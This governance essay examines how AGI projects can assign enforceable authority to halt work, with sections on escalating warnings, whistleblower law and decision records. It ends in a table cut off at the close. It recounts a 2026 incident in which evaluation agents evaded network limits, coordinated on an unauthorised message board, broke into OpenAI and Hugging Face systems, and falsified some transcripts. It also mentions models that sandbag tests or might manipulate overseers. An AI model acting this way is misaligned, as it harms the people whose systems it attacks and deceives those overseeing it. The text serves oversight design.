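# Accountability chains for AGI projects: who can halt the work, and who answers for failing to

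## What makes an accountability chain enforceable

An accountability chain is the linked set of people and bodies who must report on a project, make decisions about it, stop it when necessary, and answer for those decisions. Banks, nuclear plants and airlines have long had versions of it. Researchers and legislators now want one for artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects, which are private or public efforts to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A few of the many decisions in such a project could do serious damage if they are wrong. The chain ties each of those few to a person who can stop or change the work, and who has to answer for failing to do so when they should have.

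Many AI companies already have what looks like an accountability chain in their safety frameworks, the rules a developer sets for itself on which model capabilities call for which safeguards or pauses. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Following these frameworks was largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of the practice into law. A framework can describe committees and thresholds in detail without giving anyone the power to halt work, so its wording and the arrangements behind it matter more than whether it exists.

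### Where the work can stop

Development of a frontier model starts with pre-training, in which software running on specialised chips learns patterns from very large datasets. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers tune the model for particular kinds of task and add safety features. They test it for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Then they use it inside the company (internal deployment) and usually release it later, either as a service or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

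The stages overlap a good deal in practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. The paper also explains the risks of the period before release. A model that helps with AI research has access to the developer's code, training data and safety tests. If it pursues goals nobody intended, or if an intruder has tampered with it, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data that will train its successor. Outsiders see little of this, and although California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice both touch on internal use, neither specifies what a developer should disclose about it.

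Two published designs try to specify an accountability chain for AGI projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes seven safety features for a single project under the direct control of the US government. It takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise, but assumes that AGI may pose extreme risks and that a single project could set pause thresholds without rival companies undercutting them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) addresses existing laboratories. It proposes attaching a named person to every consequential decision, giving an outside supervisor the power to stop work, and publishing figures that compare the time spent building a system with the time spent checking it. Because it assumes that laboratories will keep competing, it starts with steps that one company can take alone and leaves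 contracts and law for later.

The designs put the stopping points in different places. Hastings-Woodhouse puts checkpoints before pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, before internal deployment, and whenever staff want to give a model access to more systems, data or computing power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let their supervisor stop training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated capability, and the use of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment. Their list does not name internal deployment separately. The supervisor's power to stop it would depend on whether a company's own research systems count as outside the sandbox, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to argue that they do not.

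Timing matters because some steps cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a model it hosts itself, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude more generally that an irreversible decision can be controlled only before the point of no return. They add that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have made it inevitable. A chain that covers only the launch meeting therefore misses most of the decisions it is meant to govern.

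### Answerability and sanction

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In an AI company, the actor could be the research director who approved a training run, and the forum could be the board of directors.

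Much of what is called accountability falls outside this definition. Publishing test results is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one, since no particular body has to read the results and ask about them. Consulting the public beforehand is participation. Bovens also separates accountability from other forms of control, such as orders and budget limits, which direct people's conduct without requiring anyone to justify it afterwards.

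An AGI project needs control before something goes wrong and accountability afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues include both in their definition of control, which is the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the work while that can still alter the outcome, with accountability for failing to use that capacity when the situation requires it. The accountability requirement matters most here because it means somebody has to defend a decision to do nothing.

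Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires a penalty. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relation into three steps: the actor gives reasons (answerability), a debate may follow, and the actor may face consequences. Some writers would still call the relation accountability if it ended with a verdict, but Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He then uses the broader term "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include bad publicity, a ruined career, or the findings of an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone.

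Bovens's broad definition of consequences works for public officials, whose careers depend on their reputations, but it is too broad for a company building AGI. A chief executive who overrides a safety warning and endures a week of hostile headlines has faced a consequence under that definition, and might well do the same again. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) makes a similar objection to relying on customers to hold companies accountable, since their only sanction is to take their business elsewhere. That sanction is too weak for the stakes and too slow for the speed at which serious harm could occur, so the paper calls instead for clear governing structures that someone enforces.

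Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the distinction to records of who decided what. Such a record provides answerability, but it provides accountability only if a review of it can lead to correction, compensation, institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction. They want the review to judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, rather than how the decision turned out. People who are judged by results learn to protect their figures, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

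### How written chains fail

In a large organisation, it is hard to find the person who should answer for a decision. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Bovens describes how such organisations act as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The problem is acute in machine learning. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that companies build software with no one responsible for all the development decisions, while scattered groups of engineers write separate parts and rely on components from elsewhere. If one team chooses the data, another trains the model, a third designs the tests, and a product group sets the launch date, each can truthfully say that it did not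 decide on the dangerous outcome.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable. It can hold the organisation liable as a body, which avoids having to search for individuals. It can also hold the person at the top answerable for everything, any member answerable for the whole, or each individual answerable for his or her own contribution. The last is the fairest and most laborious. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects to relying on the organisation alone, because individuals still have to feel the incentive. But he adds that pursuing individuals can fail too, when the forum punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome or when leaders "take responsibility" and suffer nothing for it.

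Thompson rejects the common excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway, because if it clears one person it clears every possible substitute, and then no one is responsible. A laboratory that continues past a warning because its rivals would continue is making the same excuse. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if the particular mistake was a surprise. Thompson takes "I had no choice" to mean that the official disliked the available options, and he asks what they were.

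Even with the excuses gone, the harm may exceed what identifiable individuals did wrong. Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation appoints overseers to find structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections, and if they neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame. The overseers must be knowledgeable, so that they cannot plead ignorance, and independent, so that they cannot plead pressure. He admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know an organisation best are often its friends. The alternative is an inquiry like the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose 567-page report deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission.

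A chain can also exist in full and have no effect on the work. Since the 1970s, sociologists have used "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily activity. Organisations adopt the committees and procedures that regulators, investors and customers expect, because these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve anything. When the procedures get in the way of the work, managers keep them but let the work diverge from them, and discourage close inspection that would expose the gap. This doesn't require dishonesty, since staff may sincerely believe in a review process that has never changed a decision.

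AI developers are under pressure from a public that expects caution and a market that rewards speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues predict that every laboratory will express support for their proposals and that much of what the laboratories publish will be fluent, plausible and impossible to check. They therefore ask for evidence that the proposals are in use: a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have exercised or tested under independent observation. A laboratory without such evidence should say so. They most value the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, because a high number of stops could reflect either a vigilant supervisor or careless work upstream.

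Blame can also fall on someone who had little power to prevent the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for such failures, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the operators inferred it from a reading that was wrong. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the chain of events and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Human error was still blamed in early headlines. Elish finds the same pattern after the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and in the possible manslaughter charge against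 the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

An AGI project could easily make someone responsible for decisions she has no means to control. Suppose an engineer has to approve several hundred AI-written changes a day. She signs each one but has time to understand almost none of them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) warns that a nominal human approver creates an illusion of accountability, and argues that responsibility should follow control, foreseeability, the capacity to prevent harm and formal duty. Naming one person to answer for a decision is meant to fix the problem of responsibility being spread across many people, but it can make matters worse if that person lacks the means to act.

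### Seven conditions

A link in the chain is enforceable when it meets all of the following conditions.

1. A named holder. One identifiable person owns the decision, and the record shows who held the post at the time.
2. A defined trigger. An event that other people can recognise obliges the holder to decide.
3. Power to stop. The holder can halt or change the work without first winning anyone's consent, and has done so or rehearsed it.
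4. Information. The holder sees the relevant evidence, including the unwelcome parts, without relying on the goodwill of the team under review.
5. Independence. Nobody who gains from continuing controls the holder's pay, promotion or dismissal.
6. Time to act. The warning arrives, and the decision falls due, while stopping can still change the outcome.
7. A consequence for not acting. A forum examines failures to stop, and can impose a sanction or a correction.

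Most of these conditions come from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on theories of regulation, organisations and control to arrive at authority, information, independence and accountability, with time as a constraint on all four. Here, authority means the power to stop, and accountability means the consequence for not acting. The named holder and the defined trigger are separate conditions here, although they are treated elsewhere in Rosenbacke and colleagues' design. They require every public answer to identify a decision owner, and they warn of a stop authority whose listed triggers never apply. Separating the two conditions is useful because a reader can check both from the text of a policy, before knowing how the company behaves.

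Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026), which looks for breaking points in universities' AI policies, concludes the same about the six links in its own chain, and adds that a responsible role must have powers as well as a name. During 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Because of that delay, a decision owner with every other power on the list would have had nothing to decide for about two months.

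Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the theories behind the list do not establish that their measures will work, and three of the four disclose that they develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The evidence for the seven conditions comes mainly from failures elsewhere, where one can usually identify which condition was missing. This is decent evidence that each condition is necessary, but much weaker evidence that the seven together are enough.

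### The test on one sentence

An invented but ordinary-sounding policy, "The safety committee will review serious concerns," fails all seven tests of enforceability. It comes closest to passing on the named holder, but it names a committee, so no individual member has to answer for the committee's silence. It has no clear trigger because it doesn't say who decides whether a concern is serious. The committee can review concerns but cannot stop the work. It has no right to see test results or logs, only the concerns that happen to reach it. Its members may report to the executive whose launch date is at stake. The policy sets no deadline, and nobody faces consequences if the committee never meets.

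A version that passes is longer and less comfortable to sign:

> Ruth Keller, head of model safety, decides whether work continues after a stop report. A stop report is a test result above a limit in Annex A, any contact between an agent and a system outside its sandbox, or a written warning from two technical staff. Keller may halt any training run, internal deployment or release. Within 24 hours of a report, she must halt the work or record her reasons for letting it continue; if she does neither, the work stops. She has direct access to all test results, logs and incident reports. Only the independent directors may set her pay or dismiss her. They review every stop report within 30 days, and may cut her pay or remove her for ignoring one or for letting work continue without adequate reasons.

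The figures are arbitrary, and a real policy would need a deputy for when Keller is asleep. The most important change in the rewrite is that delay stops the project instead of favouring its continuation, so Keller cannot let a warning lapse by failing to answer it. However, two mistaken or malicious employees could interrupt an expensive training run, and a decision owner who risks her job only by continuing may halt too readily. The directors would therefore have to review needless halts as well, and judge decisions to halt or continue by the reasons she had at the time.

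Wording alone cannot guarantee some of the conditions. Keller's power to stop the work is untested until she has used or rehearsed it, and she is only as independent as the directors, who may hold shares in the company. The 24 hours are ample only if the report reaches her on the day somebody first sees the problem.

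## How a warning reaches a named decision-maker

The first person to notice a dangerous result is likely to be an engineer reading test output or logs, several levels below anyone who can stop the work. She has to know that the result is reportable. She then needs a route to the decision-maker that bypasses any manager with a launch date to meet, and somebody has to record what the decision-maker did about the warning. A warning can get lost at any of these steps without anyone behaving badly.

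### What staff have to report

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that an AGI project needs reports much earlier in development than most technologies do. Someone could steal or misuse a model even while only the developer's staff are using it. Developers also can't reliably predict what a larger training run will produce, and new abilities may appear suddenly. She would therefore require technical teams to report at regular intervals (every quarter, say), each time "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a preset list. Effective compute is processing power adjusted for better algorithms, so it tracks capability more closely than a count of chips does.

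Each trigger covers a weakness in the others. A quarterly report requires a team to state in writing when nothing has happened, but a lot can happen in a quarter. The compute trigger fires more often when the project speeds up. The capability list catches unexpected developments between those two triggers, but only if someone thought to list them beforehand.

When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Under those rules, a hundredfold increase would lead to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

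The capability list is the hardest of these to write. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and disclose the results of certain safety tests, but it didn't require them to run particular tests or report particular abilities. Company frameworks were also vague. xAI's framework named the benchmarks the company would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response. Without such a score, an engineer who finds a worrying result has to persuade her colleagues to worry about it, and some of them will have good reasons to prefer another interpretation.

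Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a wide gap between the level at which staff must report an ability and the level at which work must pause. If the two levels were the same, the decision owner would first hear of a problem when the project should already have stopped. A simple calculation gives the minimum gap. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task can rise by *g* points a week, the team tests every *T* weeks, and a report takes *D* weeks to produce a decision. In the worst case, the model crosses the reporting level just after a test, so the score climbs for *T* + *D* weeks before anyone decides. The gap must be at least *g* × (*T* + *D*). With a rise of three points a week, tests every four weeks and two weeks to decide, that is at least 18 points.

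The calculation assumes that scores rise steadily and that the tests measure the right thing. A sudden jump in scores could take a model past both levels between two tests. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends very conservative reporting levels while the science of testing remains immature. Such levels will produce many reports about models that turn out to be harmless, and decision owners may start to skim them.

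Her reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates risk. With several recipients, no single manager can withhold bad news. But each recipient may also assume that another is dealing with it, so each report should be addressed to one person who must decide what to do, with the others copied.

### Urgent warnings and technical dissent

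Routine scorecards can travel by ordinary means, but a warning that a model is trying to break out of its test environment needs a faster route. For urgent messages, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send the president and other senior officials intelligence about immediate threats. According to a declassified CIA history, CRITIC's first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

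According to the fullest public description of CRITIC, from 1979, any government official could write a message. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, ran an automated system that sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an AGI project copy this, let contractors write messages too, and hold regular drills. Only the NSA could transmit a message, which deserves more caution than she gives it. An AGI project would need a rule that whoever runs the channel can't hold a message back because they disagree with it.

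CRITIC's figures also measure only delivery. They start once somebody has decided that information is critical, so they don't cover an engineer who thinks a fault is minor and never uses the channel.

Other warnings are disagreements, as when an engineer thinks that a test is too weak or that the team has explained away a bad result. Several US agencies have dissent channels for these, and Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes two types. A reporting channel makes sure leaders know about a dissenting view but barely obliges them to respond. A resolution channel obliges the organisation to examine the dispute and try to settle it. She wants an AGI project to have a resolution channel, because agencies tend to use these for technical disputes and the project's most serious dissents would be technical.

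Hastings-Woodhouse's model is the process for differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civil nuclear power. An employee who believes, for example, that the agency has overlooked a possible safety failure at a plant can submit the case to a panel of three. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and are outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal if they think the panel has not dealt with the concern. In the AGI project, internal auditors could sit on the panel, and a surrogate could argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. She thinks anonymity is important because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and retaliation has occasionally occurred even at agencies that forbid it.

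Anonymity will be hard to keep in a small technical team, where colleagues may recognise who is objecting from the argument alone. A panel also takes time to read the evidence and hear both sides, and the training run continues during that time unless someone with halt authority stops it. The NRC process therefore suits a dispute about whether a test is good enough, but it is too slow for an agent that is already outside its sandbox. A project needs both this process and a faster route, with a rule for moving a case to the faster one.

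### Legal protection for staff who warn

A dissent channel belongs to the organisation it is supposed to correct, and an employee who gets nowhere with it may want to go outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

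The laws that now reach AI staff ask for different kinds of evidence.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the person must reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or the developer has broken the act |
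| US National Defense Authorization Act for 2013 | Employees of federal contractors | There is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or one of several kinds of misconduct, such as a breach of law connected with the contract |
| EU whistleblower directive of 2019, covering breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | The information about a breach of EU law is true |

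California's law comes closest to protecting warnings about dangers that break no law, but its protection is narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments made fewer people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The act may not protect an engineer who comes across a problem outside her job description. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and few early warnings describe a danger like that.

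The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. In Hastings-Woodhouse's terms, this is a reporting channel, because directors must receive the warning but don't have to resolve it. A warning could also take up to three months to reach them, which is a long time in AI development.

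The federal contractor rule would matter most in the government-run project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. She doubts that it would protect many people there, because experts disagree so much about the size and timing of AI risks that a "substantial and specific" danger would be hard to prove. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has learned to hide its abilities. The engineer would struggle to call that danger substantial and specific, but could easily explain why telling an auditor would make a disaster less likely. But the looser test would also protect many mistaken warnings, including some that contain secrets a rival or a hostile state would like to have. According to the federal Office of Special Counsel, it is untested whether existing law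 covers the use of an internal dissent channel.

In August 2026, Congress was still considering bills written specifically for AI staff. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about the minimum a federal AI law should contain. They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but listed whistleblower protection among further measures that deserved attention.

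Even a broad right is hard to use if the employee must show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees learn that objecting can get them dismissed.

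### The decision record

Once a warning arrives, the decision owner may halt the work, change it or carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record of that choice before anyone acts on it. It would set out the evidence and its source, any objection raised in advance, the decision owner's name, and whether there was still time to stop or reverse the decision, with the outcome added once it is known.

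Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come before the decision, because if staff log an objection afterwards, the record shows only that somebody heard it too late to change the decision. They want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the project going ahead, and they want the record to show whether the decision owner accepted, overrode or ignored it.

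An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary with the decision owner's name, whether anyone had challenged the decision, and what followed. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so a junior engineer could object without revealing it to future employers. A government project could classify the contents of a record but could not hide its existence.

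Rosenbacke and colleagues add a register for AI agents, because an agent keeps carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs or forgotten it. Each entry would name the agent's owner and state its purpose in one line written by the owner. The agent would get only the permissions that purpose requires, and would shut down on its expiry date unless somebody extended the date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, while only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and they treat its figures as rough.

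A register that lists each agent's permissions and owner makes some vague worries into clear breaches. If an agent's entry gives it no internet access, any internet access is a breach, and the person who spots it knows whom to call. But a single set of evaluations at a large developer can launch tens of thousands of agents, so in practice one person would have to own a whole batch, with one purpose and one set of permissions for all of them. The system monitoring the agents has to produce the log of what they did, since an agent that can write its own log can also falsify it.

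These records affect what people can later claim not to have known. Harm is foreseeable when a reasonable person in the same post, with the information available, would have expected it as a real possibility. After an accident, people often argue about which information was available. A dated record naming its recipient settles much of that argument, even if the recipient was an executive who chose not to open the file. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a laboratory that publishes its arrangements can no longer claim afterwards that nobody knew.

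People who expect lawyers to read the record may write less down. A manager has a reason to raise her doubts in conversation instead, and a company has a reason to define "consequential decision" narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reviews in which nobody would be punished for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. That will reassure people who expect to decide carefully and have the time to do it. For everyone else, the record has to be compulsory, and a missing record has to count against the person who should have made it.

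### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems. The report includes enough dates to trace the warnings through the company.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no escalation to the leaders responsible for incidents |
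| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and found the message board | They advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access |
| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
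| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents' activity, and then to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | They stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI staff had twice found the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it when they restarted the evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that what one team saw in late May was not apparent to those leaders, and says it is still reviewing the practices that led to this.

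At least three groups could have changed what happened. The team members who saw the agent in May could have raised an alarm, though OpenAI has not said whether any rule required them to. The on-call staff could have recommended a stop on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The leaders of the July response had the power to interrupt work, since they took a service offline, and they could have kept the evaluations closed until someone explained what the agents were doing.

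Staff acted quickly once they recognised the problem. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the evaluation runs at 17:37. Nearly eight weeks had passed since the May sighting. Of the seven conditions for an enforceable chain, the power to stop was present, but the trigger and the information failed.

The staff involved deserve some allowance for hindsight. The evaluation tested whether agents could attack software, so alarming activity was expected, and a responder on 27 June could reasonably have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. This is a reason to tie triggers to boundaries, such as "any contact between an agent and a system outside its sandbox", so that responders do not have to judge how alarming the contact looks. Stopping one evaluation in June also might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents had learned some of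 this behaviour in training.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions like the one of 27 June on record. OpenAI has published the evidence behind that decision and the outcome, but not who owned it or whether anyone challenged it. The word "advised" leaves unclear whether the on-call staff were deciding or recommending, and if they were recommending, to whom. The chronology at the end of the technical report lists dozens of events, most of them actions by agents, but omits both the May sighting and the June decision.

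OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it required several specialist teams. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, with triggers graded by severity, a route for escalating what staff or monitors notice, a list of teams that must take part, and clearer authority to decide on pauses, containment and restarting suspended work. The authority over restarts directly addresses the mistake of 7 July. The published outline does not specify who is responsible for these decisions or set deadlines, and OpenAI was still developing the severity levels in August.

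Whistleblower protection would probably have made little difference. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tried to silence the team that saw the agent in May. A team member who wanted to go to the authorities would have had to argue that one agent's forbidden internet access pointed to a danger large enough to count as catastrophic under California law. The law also required little reporting from companies. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites a legal analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report even the completed intrusion.

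Outside investigators have looked mainly at the agents. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the unauthorised communication and about 700 in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, which supports keeping agents away from their own logs. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope, so they did not examine why the May warning led to no action.

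METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but discloses that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. An investigator who depends on invitations is in a weaker position than one who can require access.

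The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up the case in September. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. The summary of the panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but made no recommendations.

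*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about models. Tucker and colleagues are right that a better-aligned model would not repair an escalation process that lost the same observation twice. But the panel did criticise OpenAI's security practices, and its worry about concealment also bears on escalation, since staff can pass on only what they can see. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi, who is much more worried about misaligned models than Tucker and colleagues are, similarly complains that OpenAI's own report contained little reflection on decision-making or safety culture.

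Other developers can no longer call such an incident unforeseeable. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Nobody had noticed the evidence in Anthropic's logs until then.

Almost everything known about what happened inside OpenAI between late May and 7 July comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough inquiry would need complete transcripts and staff interviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that a House subcommittee has asked OpenAI for a briefing. State officials may get further because they can compel answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before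 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

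## Authority to stop work inside the project

OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June could have stopped the evaluation on their own authority. Hastings-Woodhouse would settle this before a project begins by letting any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run immediately. More senior people would then decide how long the halt lasts.

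### From the first halt to the restart

Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol begins when an employee suspects that further work on a model could cause extreme harm very soon. The model may be pursuing goals nobody gave it, trying to get out of its training environment, or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers, or it may have crossed a preset limit. The employee tells a contact person, who carries out the halt, and nobody else has to agree. Pausing a single run is technically simple, so she expects any delay to come from getting permission.

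Senior staff would take turns as the contact person. Whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it.

The employee then has to justify the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a report to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within the hour. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch would hear a few hours later. Staff can settle the matter without the board, but she warns them against hasty patches, which can teach a model to cheat or deceive. If they don't settle it, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. She suggests requiring a supermajority to restart.

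The protocol is unclear about what happens when an approver does nothing. Longer pauses need increasingly senior sign-off, which implies that a pause lapses if nobody signs. But training may resume only after a safety case, which implies that the run stays paused. If pauses do lapse, and the compliance team is too busy with another incident to read the report, the run restarts after an hour although nobody has looked into the problem.

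The US rule for offshore oil and gas work, adopted in 2013, avoids this gap. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, anyone on a facility may stop work that creates an imminent danger, and the people doing the work must comply immediately. The work stays stopped until one designated person determines that the danger has gone, and the operator must put that decision in writing. Everyone must know who that person is, including when the role passes to someone else. By contrast, none of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), which include laws and company frameworks, fully explains when a halted system may run again.

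Project leaders may be the first to learn of some dangers, such as a diplomatic crisis with a state alarmed by American progress, so Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the President alone order an immediate halt to training. She wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch, so the President would have to go through the same contact person as the junior engineer. Both routes depend on one person answering the phone, which is a good reason to keep a deputy on duty and to forbid the contact person from weighing the merits of a halt before carrying it out.

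### Checkpoints and the default

Emergency halts deal with problems during a run. For planned steps, Hastings-Woodhouse uses her four checkpoints, from the start of pre-training to any expansion of a model's permissions. At each one, the technical team presents a safety case, and work proceeds only if a supermajority of the board approves. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so two could block the work. The board could also approve internal use for some purposes and refuse it for others.

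Safety cases come from older industries. The NRC expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and it requires emergency plans before a plant can operate. Nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for an advanced AI model. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a valve. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write watertight safety cases for them. She concludes that the project will probably have to pause if it keeps to its standard.

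That conclusion depends on the default, meaning what happens when nobody can prove anything either way.

| Situation | Work continues unless someone stops it | Work stops unless the board approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed a danger | Continues | Continues only with a convincing safety case |
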